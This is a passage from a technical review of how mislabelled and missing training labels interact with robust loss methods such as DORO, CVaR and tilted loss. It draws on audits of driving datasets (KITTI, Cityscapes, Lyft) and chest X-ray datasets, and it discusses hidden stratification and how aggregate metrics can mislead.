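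Kumar and colleagues object that DORO wastes data because it guards against the worst possible corruption. Zhai and colleagues say that DORO discards no data, since a sample dropped from one batch can still be used in a later one. Both descriptions are accurate, but a rare sample whose loss is among the largest in every batch it appears in will never affect the network.

Kumar and colleagues prefer to cap the weights. In the ten-loss example, suppose the tilted loss with $t = 1$ treats every loss above 2 as 2 when it calculates the weights. The rare and mislabelled samples then get 31% each, even if their losses are swapped. The cap thus avoids the worst outcome in either case, but the wrong label still gets three times its ordinary weight in training. Kumar and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet and nearly two on a set of language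 tasks. These overall figures don't show whether it helped the rarest cases.

### Whether a large loss is a fault or a target

Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, show that the effect of giving high-loss samples more weight depends heavily on what those samples are. They adapted the tilted loss to data that arrive one sample at a time, where the usual formula reduces to the ordinary loss because there are no other samples to compare each one with. Their version multiplies each sample's gradient by $e^{t\ell_i}$.

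In one synthetic test, 90% of the points lay near a line and 10% lay near a parallel line four units higher. The task was to find the lower line. A tilt of $-0.5$ recovered it, but a tilt of $+0.5$ pulled the estimate towards the outliers. In another test, the classifier had to detect the unusual 10%. A tilt of $+0.2$ found more of them but raised more false alarms, while a tilt of $-0.2$ missed about half.

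The researchers knew in each test whether the unusual points were errors or cases the model should learn, and used that knowledge to choose the sign of the tilt. They leave automating this choice to future work. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use the data to choose the size of the tilt in regression problems, but only for negative tilts, so they assume in advance that large losses are suspect. A road dataset contains both kinds of sample, so a single sign for the whole dataset will be wrong for one of them. An engineer needs information beyond the loss to treat them differently.

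### Using known groups

One source of such information is the group to which a sample belongs. Li and colleagues apply the tilt twice, first to the samples within each group and then to the groups:

$$R_g = \frac{1}{\tau} \log \left( \frac{1}{m_g} \sum_{i \in g} e^{\tau \ell_i} \right), \qquad J = \frac{1}{t} \log \left( \sum_g \frac{m_g}{m}\, e^{t R_g} \right)$$

where group $g$ has $m_g$ samples. A negative $\tau$ reduces the weight of samples that fit badly compared with the rest of their group. A positive $t$ raises the weight of groups that do badly as a whole. A crawling pedestrian in a group of other crawling pedestrians would gain weight with the group, while a wrong label in that group would lose weight.

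They tested this on HIV-1, a two-class dataset. They first reduced the rare class to one sample for every 20 of the common class, then shuffled the labels among 30% of the samples. The table includes focal loss, which gives less weight to samples the model already fits well.

| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, 30% shuffled | Overall, 30% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50.3% | 24.0% | 83.1% |
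| Generalised cross-entropy | 50.3% | 32.4% | 84.9% |
| A regularised form of DRO | 62.2% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| Focal loss | 80.6% | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| Tilted loss on classes and samples | 83.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% |

DRO improved accuracy on the rare class by 12 points over training on the average loss when the labels were clean, but did far worse than the average loss when labels were shuffled. Label noise reduced the double tilt's accuracy by only about six points.

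The groups here were the recorded classes, which were fairly reliable because the noise was added by shuffling labels. Shuffling keeps the number of rare labels the same, so about 71% of the samples labelled as rare were labelled correctly. By contrast, in the earlier road example with 2% symmetric noise, 296 of 10,000 images were labelled "pedestrian" and 198 of those labels were wrong. A negative tilt within that group could suppress the real pedestrians, since they are the minority.

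Engineers can avoid this by defining groups from information that doesn't depend on the label, such as the time of day, the weather or whether there is a parked van. Most labels within each group still have to be right. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the method works only if engineers know the groups in advance, whereas one purpose of DRO is to protect groups that nobody has listed.

### Using annotators and repeated labels

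Knowing who labelled each sample can also help. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. They treated each annotator's samples as a group and applied a tilt of $-2$ to the groups. The network reached 82.5% accuracy, about the same as when they removed the samples labelled by the 80 random annotators. An earlier method designed for this problem reached 77.7%.

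This approach protects rare samples because each image's weight depends on its annotator's average loss. If each annotator labels 500 images, one rare, correctly labelled image with a loss of 5 adds only 0.01 to the average, which lowers the weight of all 500 images by about 2%. But images from an annotator with an average loss of 4 get about 1/1,600 of the weight given to images from an annotator with an average of 0.3.

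Li and colleagues also replaced the shuffled labels on HIV-1 with labels from ten simulated annotators, three of whom chose at random. With tilts on annotators and classes, accuracy on the rare class was 80.6%, slightly better than the 77.8% in the table, but the noise came from a different source.

In both tests, the bad annotators labelled everything badly. Real annotators who are careful with ordinary images may all miss the same half-hidden pedestrian, and then no annotator's average loss stands out. An annotator assigned the most difficult images could have a high average loss despite being the most accurate, and the method would then reduce the weight of those images. Assigning images to annotators at random would avoid this second problem.

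Several annotators' labels for the same image give more direct evidence of whether a label is correct. Annotators tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence when an image is hard to see than when it is clear but unusual, such as a sharp photograph of a person crawling.

### Using the course of training

Training history can reveal many wrong labels, but published scores may not show how well it separates them from rare correct samples. For example, Moturu and colleagues reported a score of 98% in 2026 for ranking mislabelled scans as more suspicious than correct ones. That score averages over all the correct scans, most of which are ordinary. If 1% of the correct scans were rare, a detector that ranked all of those rare scans as more suspicious than every mislabelled one could still score 99%.

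A safety test of a detector would report its score on rare, correctly labelled samples separately, because filtering can remove them. In the 2025 benchmark on skin lesions, selection by small loss discarded two rare classes completely. Until a detector passes such a test, an engineer who combines it with CVaR risks deleting the rare samples that CVaR was supposed to protect.

### Using trusted samples

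Checking labels by hand works well with methods that concentrate on large losses, because those methods produce a short list of samples to check. In the earlier example of 10,000 road images, the 100 with wrong labels and the 20 showing rare postures all have large losses. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.012$ would train only on these 120 images, and 83% of their labels would be wrong. If someone checks all 120 and corrects the 100 wrong labels, CVaR can safely give the 20 rare images more weight.

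The list of images with the largest losses changes during training. Once the network has fitted the first 120, someone has to check the images that replace them.

Engineers can also use trusted samples to compare objectives, much as Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with known groups. For example, an engineer could train one network with DORO and another with full weight on every large loss, then test both on 50 checked images of crawling pedestrians. If a network detects half of them, the standard error of its detection rate is about 7 percentage points, so the test would show a large difference between the networks but could miss a small one. The engineer needs such a set for each rare case that matters, and none of the images may come from the training data.

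## Missing and wrong labels in driving data

The earlier road examples gave each image a single label. In real driving data, annotators are supposed to draw a rectangle around every pedestrian, car and cyclist in an image, but they sometimes miss one. If they miss a pedestrian, training treats the place where that person stands as empty.

### How a detector learns from boxes

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. During training it produces many candidate boxes for each image, and the training algorithm compares them with the boxes that annotators drew. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

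$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

Matching rules differ between detectors. Typically, a candidate whose IoU with an annotator's box is at least 0.5 gets that box's class as its label, and a second loss trains the detector to move the candidate's edges towards the box's. A candidate that matches no box gets the label "background".

An annotator who doesn't draw a box around a pedestrian therefore labels that person as background. This trains the detector to predict "background" there, and as with other wrong labels, the effect is strongest when the detector gives "pedestrian" a high probability. Several candidate boxes often cover the same person, and each adds to the effect.

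A badly placed box can do similar harm. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the annotator's box is 20 pixels too far to one side. A candidate that fits the pedestrian perfectly has an IoU of only 1/3 with the annotator's box, so training labels it "background" and labels one that matches the misplaced box "pedestrian".

Most candidates show only road, buildings or sky, so many detectors use focal loss to give these easy candidates less weight. For a candidate labelled as background, focal loss typically multiplies the cross-entropy by $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to an object. An unmarked pedestrian with a probability of 0.9 has about 230 times the loss of an empty patch with a probability of 0.01 under cross-entropy, and about 1.9 million times under focal loss. Focal loss thus shifts training weight towards missing boxes, much as CVaR shifts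 it towards mislabelled samples.

One safeguard is to mark areas where annotators did not label every object. KITTI, a widely used set of street images published in 2012, marks these areas as "don't care" regions. They protect the detector only if the training code ignores candidate detections inside them.

### Deciding what the right label is

Auditing labels requires a better set to compare them with. For *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) inspected the 46 validation scenes of the Lyft Level 5 dataset themselves. A commercial vendor had drawn three-dimensional boxes around objects recorded by cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

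Experts miss objects too. In data from the researchers' own organisation, the labelling vendor and the first internal audit both missed a motorcycle that passed close to the car. It was visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) used votes to relabel pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. Several annotators marked every human they could find. Other annotators then answered whether each box showed a real human and what the person was doing. Each question got at least 11 answers, and more if people disagreed, for an average of 48 answers per box. The probability that a box contains a pedestrian is the share of "real human" answers multiplied by the share of "walking, running or standing" answers. For example, shares of 90% and 80% give a probability of 0.72.

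This follows KITTI's classes, which separate pedestrians from seated people and cyclists. But annotators would probably choose "other activity" for a person crawling across the road. That person's pedestrian probability would then be close to zero, so the corrected labels would leave out someone a car has to brake for.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) extended the voting to seven KITTI classes, to Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, and to two general image collections. Three annotators marked objects one after another, two drew or corrected each box, and at least 11 chose its class. A box counted if one class received more than half the votes. Annotators saw a suggested class, which can bias them. When the researchers removed the suggestion in a test, the average share of votes for that class fell by six percentage points on Cityscapes, but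 there was no such fall on KITTI.

The new labels are more complete but still miss some objects. When experts reviewed samples of the images, they estimated that the original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. For Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%. Relabelling also lost some real objects. Of 849 KITTI boxes that appeared only in the original labels, reviewers judged 594 valid. Class labels did not measurably improve. An estimated 3.4% of the original KITTI boxes and 3.5% of the new ones had severe class errors. The new labels are therefore more useful for identifying missing boxes in the original data than for identifying wrong classes.

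### How many boxes are wrong

Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes, or 70%. There were too many errors to count box by box, so the audit doesn't give an error rate per object. Since a scene contains many objects over many seconds, most scenes could have an error even if most boxes were right.

In a 2025 audit of KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues report that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. They counted only boxes at least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions and with a pedestrian probability of at least 0.8. Under those conditions, 97 pedestrians had no box and 109 had an ill-fitting one. The percentage is these 206 errors divided by the sum of the errors and the 896 original boxes. Lowering the required probability to 0.5 raises the counts to 228 missing and 156 ill-fitting boxes. Dropping the size and region limits as well gives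 862 errors, or 49%.

The figure of "at least 18%" depends on the size limit. With a minimum height of 40 pixels, the same calculation gives 13%. The calculation also counts a pedestrian with an ill-fitting box twice in the denominator, once as an original box and once as an error. The share of pedestrians with no box is easier to relate to training, and is about 10% at the higher probability threshold (97 of 993) and 20% at the lower one (228 of 1,124).

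The 2026 audit gives counts for all classes. A box is missing if no original box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.1, and misaligned if the highest IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. It is misclassified if it nearly coincides with an original box labelled as a different class.

| Boxes counted | Missing | Misaligned | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| KITTI, outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 6,698 | 1,021 |
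| KITTI, outside those regions, at least 40 pixels high | 545 | 2,301 | 704 |
| Cityscapes, all | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 |
| Cityscapes, at least 40 pixels high | 2,477 | 1,501 | 70 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in every dataset. For KITTI, this is true only if the "don't care" regions are included. Outside those regions, misaligned boxes are as common as missing ones overall, and four times as common among larger objects. The Cityscapes counts probably understate misaligned and misclassified boxes, because annotators of its training images saw the original boxes and only added to them.

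About 95% of KITTI's missing boxes, including those in "don't care" regions, are less than 40 pixels high, compared with just over half in Cityscapes. About 70% of KITTI's misclassified boxes are at least 40 pixels high.

A small box can still matter for safety. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a standing person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres, and a car travelling at 100 km/h needs far more than 31 metres to stop. A crawling person 0.6 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at 11 metres, so a filter that removes boxes under 40 pixels to exclude distant people also excludes a crawling person just over 11 metres away.

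### What happens to detectors

The 2026 study tested detectors against the original and new labels, using average precision, which combines the share of labelled objects found with the share of detections that are correct. The score is averaged over classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The first three detectors in the table were trained on each dataset's original labels, but Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, was not.

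| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

The trained detectors may have learned to treat unmarked objects as background, which would explain the KITTI results. Grounding DINO's score probably rose because many of its correct detections had counted as false alarms under the original labels.

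Missing boxes are unlikely to explain the whole drop, however. RT-DETR's score fell from 80.2 to 44.4 even on large objects, which annotators seldom miss. The researchers found no explicit labelling rules for KITTI and wrote their own, so the new labels may draw boxes or separate classes differently. Detectors trained on the new KITTI labels also scored 36 to 44 points lower on the original labels than detectors trained on the originals, which suggests that the two sets of labels define partly different tasks.

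Cityscapes is a fairer comparison because its labels changed less. Training on the new labels raised scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points when measured against the new labels, and changed them by −0.5 to +0.7 points when measured against the original ones. Better labels may have helped, but only a little.

None of these scores shows how the number of missed pedestrians changed. A detector could improve its average score by finding more parked cars while missing the same number of people. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), also criticises average metrics because they give distant and nearby objects equal weight, although nearby objects are usually more relevant to safety.

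The evidence from Lyft is weaker still. Kang and colleagues found that a detector trained on their organisation's audited data worked better than one trained on the Lyft labels, and they attributed this mainly to label quality. But the two datasets also differed in sensors, classes and sampling rate. A direct test would be to remove boxes from a carefully labelled dataset, retrain the same detector, and count the pedestrians it misses at each distance.

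### Finding errors automatically

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so several tools use a detector to suggest where the labels might be wrong. The simplest approach is to look for confident detections with no matching labelled box.

Kang and colleagues' tool, Fixy, also uses time, linking a detector's overlapping boxes across successive lidar frames into tracks. It discards any track that a human has labelled and ranks the rest by how typical their volume and speed are among existing labels. A consistent track with the size and speed of a truck is probably a truck that the annotator missed. In Lyft scenes with known errors, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for an earlier rule-based check that ranked suggestions by the detector's confidence.

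The researchers exhaustively checked one 15-second scene from their own data to measure how many errors Fixy misses. Annotators had missed 24 objects, and Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each class included 18 of them, or 75%. One scene is little evidence that Fixy would find the same share in general. Ranking by typical size and speed is also likely to work badly for unusual objects. A crawling person, for example, differs in shape and speed from most labelled pedestrians.

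The 2025 KITTI study found a larger gap. In its main comparison, the voted labels contained 330 pedestrians that the original labels had missed or boxed badly. The detector YOLOX proposed only 186 of them, so 44% would have gone undetected even if reviewers had checked every proposal. Another detector, Cascade R-CNN, proposed 260 and missed 21%. Under looser conditions, including no minimum size, up to 66% went undetected. The 44% and 66% figures are the worst among the detectors tested, but with any detector, reviewers can't confirm an error that it never proposes. A detector trained on the same incomplete labels may have learned to overlook the same pedestrians.

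The 2026 study avoided this limit by using Grounding DINO with a very low confidence threshold and accepting any proposal with an IoU of at least 0.1. The proposals covered more than 99% of the known errors in both driving datasets. But on KITTI only 1.8% of them were real errors, so reviewers would have to check about 56 proposals to find each one. Collecting 11 votes takes about 18 seconds per box, so finding each real error would take about 17 minutes.

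Checking only the top-ranked proposals saves work but misses some errors. At the best balance between the two, ranking by detector confidence found 62% of the KITTI errors, and 57% of the proposals it flagged were real errors. For Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. Three specialised methods scored worse on both datasets by the study's combined measure, although earlier work had reported good results for such methods on artificial errors.

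Artificial errors are easier to produce than real ones, but they may train a tool to detect the wrong things. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues trained a network on labels in which they had randomly deleted objects, changed classes or added objects that don't exist. The method outperformed existing ones in nearly all tests on simulated errors, and the researchers released 459 real errors identified in Cityscapes. However, they altered only Cityscapes objects with an area of at least 800 pixels. A standing pedestrian 40 pixels high and 16 wide covers at most 640, so the training included no artificial errors on the small objects that annotators often miss.

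### When correction adds errors

After a tool finds a suspect box, someone still has to decide whether it is wrong. The 2025 KITTI study compared faster and slower ways of doing this. The fastest collected 11 answers to the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" and took 38 seconds per box. It introduced several hundred new errors when measured against the most thorough labels, which took 125 seconds per box. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality correction added more errors than it removed.

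Random variation in the votes explains part of this. Suppose nine in ten people would call an object a pedestrian, and the audit requires at least 80% of the votes. With 11 voters, it would reject the object by chance about 9% of the time. With 48 voters, this falls to about 2%. But more votes do not help if most people make the same mistake.

Fully automatic repair is even riskier, because a detector that has learned to treat half-hidden people as background may mark the few correct boxes around them for deletion.

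Engineers can reduce the damage by leaving doubtful candidates out of the loss until someone has checked them. Detection training loses little from this, since each image supplies many other background candidates. But if engineers exclude every roadside figure that resembles a person, the detector will not learn to tell such figures from pedestrians, and false alarms will increase.

### Road accidents and recalls

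Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch follow the safety standard ISO 21448 in describing how a flaw in development can lead to dangerous driving. Poor labels, for example, can create a weakness in the network that stays hidden until some condition on the road triggers it. The network then gives a wrong output, which may make the car do something dangerous. They also list a loss function that ignores the severity of mistakes as a possible source of weakness. A car's logs can show the wrong output and what the car did next, but not how the weakness arose.

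In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

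Two Waymo recalls in 2024 also involved unusual situations or misjudged objects. The first came after two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The second came after a car hit a utility pole. The software had given the pole a low damage score, underestimating the harm a collision would cause.

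None of these three explanations includes wrong training labels or average-loss training as a cause of the accident, but either could still have contributed. To find out, investigators would need the training data as well as the car's logs. They would have to find and correct the relevant labels, retrain the network several times, and check whether it still made the same mistake. To test the effect of average-loss training, they would have to keep the data fixed and change the loss instead.

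## Wrong labels in medical images

A medical image can be mislabelled even when the radiologist has done nothing wrong. A radiologist may leave an enlarged heart out of a report because the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows about it, but software that turns the report into training labels will record the heart as normal.

### Where diagnostic labels come from

Most large chest X-ray datasets take their labels from written reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes 377,110 images with 14 labels, which two text-analysis tools extracted from radiologists' reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar set of 224,316 images with an extra label for uncertain findings. Developers can test how well such labels match the reports. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) gives an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines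 the share of findings in the reports that the labels include with the share of positive labels that are right. A high score doesn't show that the reports mention everything visible in the images.

Labels from a single reader reflect that person's habits. For MURA, a set of 40,561 arm and shoulder X-rays, radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their usual report. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) rechecked 714 cases and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Many radiologists had apparently taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

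Panels of experts catch one member's mistakes, but not mistakes that all the members share. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of diabetic eye disease in Liberia, a specialist decided only the cases on which two optometrists disagreed, so a mistake that both made would go uncorrected. Many datasets are also labelled without a panel. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging products. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more, and the number was not reported for the rest.

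For cancer, the strongest evidence usually comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. The needle can miss the tumour. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. Doctors biopsy only patients they suspect of having cancer, so a patient whose tumour nobody noticed stays labelled as healthy in the dataset.

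### Chest X-ray labels checked against the images

Three audits compared report-based labels with what radiologists saw in the images. Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays, and counted how many positive labels were right under a strict rule close to clinical practice and under a permissive one that accepted any plausible case. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, used 500 CheXpert studies. One radiologist labelled the reports, and the majority vote of five others, who saw only the images, was the reference. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists review 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR.

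The second and third audits measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two sets of labels agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14, positive labels that were right | CheXpert, kappa | MIMIC-CXR, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
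| Enlarged heart | 52% to 70% | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Fluid around the lung | 70% to 74% | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 50% to 80% | −0.01 to 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Fluid in the lung | 40% to 76% | 0.34 to 0.49 | – |
| Collapsed lung | 90% | – | – |
| Emphysema | 10% to 14% | – | – |

The ChestX-ray14 ranges run from the result under the strict rule to the result under the permissive one. The CheXpert ranges depend on whether Jain and colleagues counted uncertain report labels as wrong or right.

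The emphysema labels failed because the word can mean either the lung disease or air trapped under the skin, and in 86% of the images the report referred to the trapped air. Most other errors have less to do with the software. All the enlarged-heart labels in ChestX-ray14 matched the reports by its creators' estimate, but at most 70% matched the images.

In the MIMIC-CXR audit, the labels recorded only 14 of 1,080 enlarged hearts, so a negative label was almost no evidence that a heart was normal in size. Of the 1,066 missed cases, the report explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 and didn't mention one in the other 1,011 (95%). Positive labels were good evidence, since 14 of the 16 were correct.

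This result may not hold for other patients. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues left out intensive-care patients and X-rays from portable machines. They also chose the sample so that half the patients had enlarged hearts, which is why nearly half of the images labelled "No Finding" (979 of 1,998) showed an enlarged heart. The share in the full dataset would be lower. But in the CheXpert audit, the reader of the reports also missed many enlarged hearts, 101 of 151 (67%).

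Errors also occur in the other direction. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found no abnormality in the images for 194 reports (20%) labelled abnormal. Jain and colleagues found 65 cases in which the report recorded fluid around the lung but the panel reading the images did not. The reporting radiologists had often seen earlier scans and wrote that the fluid had decreased. Such a label can be correct for the patient even though a network cannot learn it from that image.

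### Adding and correcting errors

*CliQ-RRG* (2026) tested how extra label errors affect a system that drafts chest X-ray reports, by corrupting a share of the disease labels used in the first stage of training on MIMIC-CXR. The disease classifier's F1 score fell from 0.505 without added noise to 0.481 with 10% of labels corrupted, 0.446 with 20% and 0.402 with 30%. The baseline also contained errors, since the original labels came from reports.

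F1 combines missed disease and false alarms in one score, so working out the number of missed patients from it requires an assumption. Suppose a disease affects 50 of 1,000 patients and the classifier makes as many false alarms as misses. At an F1 of 0.505 it misses 49.5% of the patients with the disease, and at 0.402 it misses 59.8%, or about five more people. The share of missed patients rises by about ten percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only about one, from 95.0% to 94.0%.

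*Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* reports that classifiers of tissue slides maintained their performance with up to about 10% wrong labels in a two-class task and 20% in tasks on lung and colon cancer. But if the wrong labels mostly mark sick patients as healthy, the network may miss more disease without a drop in its overall score, because it may also raise fewer false alarms, which can offset the missed cases.

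Artificial noise can also contain a different mix of errors from real noise. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* changed positive labels to negative at rates of 10% to 40%, and negative labels to positive at a quarter of those rates, to imitate report-based labels. At the highest level, a finding present in 50 of 1,000 images would keep 30 correct positive labels and gain 95 false ones, so only 24% of its positive labels would be correct. In the MIMIC-CXR audit, the labels wrongly recorded an enlarged heart in two of 1,080 patients. For rare findings, the experiment mostly tests the effect of false positives, which do the most damage at low decision thresholds, while the audit found mostly omissions.

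The benefit of correcting labels is less certain. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* used health records, not images, to predict diabetes in pregnancy. The records missed 564 of 3,952 cases (14%), and 771 of the 4,159 diagnoses they contained were wrong. Correcting the training labels hardly changed the model's performance, but correcting the test labels raised its measured average precision. The model was a logistic regression, which has far less capacity to memorise individual labels than a deep network.

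Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues trained a network on 1,453 images with expert labels for enlarged hearts. On 308 test images, it detected 86% of the enlarged hearts and correctly ruled out enlargement in 70.5% of the others. This shows that a network can learn to recognise the condition from expert labels. They didn't train a comparison network on report labels, because those labels contained almost no positive cases, so the study doesn't show how much correcting the labels helps.

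### The collapsed-lung detector

Even correct labels can hide a dangerous weakness in a network if they group together patients whose images look different. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call such unlabelled subgroups hidden stratification. Their main example is a network trained on ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

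A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain and calculated the AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Patients labelled with a collapsed lung | AUC |
|---|---|
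| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall figure looked good because 80% of the positive cases in the test set had a drain. Suppose a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 50% in those without. Among 100 positive cases, 80 with a drain and 20 without, it finds 76 and 10 respectively, or 86% overall. In an emergency department, patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain, so the same detector would find only half of the collapsed lungs. Missing the other half is dangerous because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

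Training to minimise average loss encourages this, because a network that learns to recognise drains can lower its loss on four fifths of the positive samples without learning what a collapsed lung looks like. In some treated patients the lung had already re-expanded, so the drain was the only visible clue.

Label errors may exaggerate this gap. Oakden-Rayner's audit found that only 60% of the positive labels without a drain were right, and the hidden-subgroup study describes labelling the drains but not correcting the diagnoses. If 40% of the cases without a drain were really negative and the model scored them like other negatives, an AUC of 0.77 would correspond to 0.95 on the correctly labelled cases, because $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. That is the extreme case. The radiologist's review of missed patients suggests that the weakness is at least partly real, but its size will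 remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with corrected diagnoses.

The study's hip-fracture example used a cleaner dataset. A network with an AUC of 0.994 missed 1.9% of 643 fractures overall, but 10% of the subtle ones and 9% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 10% figure is based on about four missed patients.

Finding such groups is hard when nobody has recorded them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered test images by their features in the network. In the collapsed-lung data, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the important groups in MURA. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because training encourages networks to ignore variations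 in how an image was taken, so their features may not reveal these variations. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that unrecorded groups also limit most methods for improving the worst group's results.

### Averages at a new hospital

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) looked for hidden failures without defining the groups in advance. They asked whether the models that do best on familiar data also do best on data from a new place. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four datasets to distinguish images with any finding from images with none, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were generally more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86.

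They then searched for a subset of the new images on which this relationship reversed. Their algorithm, OODSelect, gives each image a selection value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values to minimize the correlation in a subset of a chosen size. They checked the result on models not used in the search. A subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 chest X-rays had a correlation of −0.60.

Overall accuracy can hide a reversal in the ranking of two models, even when the reversal occurs in most of the data. Suppose model B is better than model A on familiar data. On 77% of the new images, A is right 72% of the time and B 70%. On the other 23%, A is right 60% of the time and B 90%. B's overall accuracy on the new images is 75% and A's is 69%, although A is better for most patients.

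Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of new data. The range comes from this comparison of datasets:

| Task | New data | Largest subset with a reversed relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest X-rays | Another hospital | 75% |
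| Cancer in tissue slides | Two other hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Toxic online comments | Other demographic groups | 50% |
| Objects in photographs | Another collection | 30% |
| Animals in photographs | Another camera location | 25% |
| Objects in several art styles | Sketches | 6% |

Each percentage is the share of the new data in the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The hospital figures range from 25% to 75%, so the 6% is not one of them. None of the figures is a share of misdiagnosed patients. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the best model overall need not be the worst on the subset.

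Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, in which a feature such as a hospital's image markings predicts the label in one place but not in another. Wrong test labels could produce the same pattern. If an image shows an enlarged heart but is labelled "No Finding", a model that detects the enlargement is marked wrong. The MIMIC-CXR audit found many such images, and better models would score worse on them.

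The researchers checked whether the subsets were simply difficult, and found a correlation near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. But this check doesn't exclude mislabelled images that weak models "get right" by overlooking the disease. One of the conditions on which better models did worse was an enlarged central chest cavity, for which Jain and colleagues found a kappa below 0.1 in CheXpert. However, general image-and-text models that hadn't been trained for the task showed no reversal on the chest X-ray subset (their correlation was 0.94), though label errors alone might be expected to affect them too. Having radiologists relabel a few hundred images from inside and outside the subset would help separate the two explanations.

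### Disagreement among doctors

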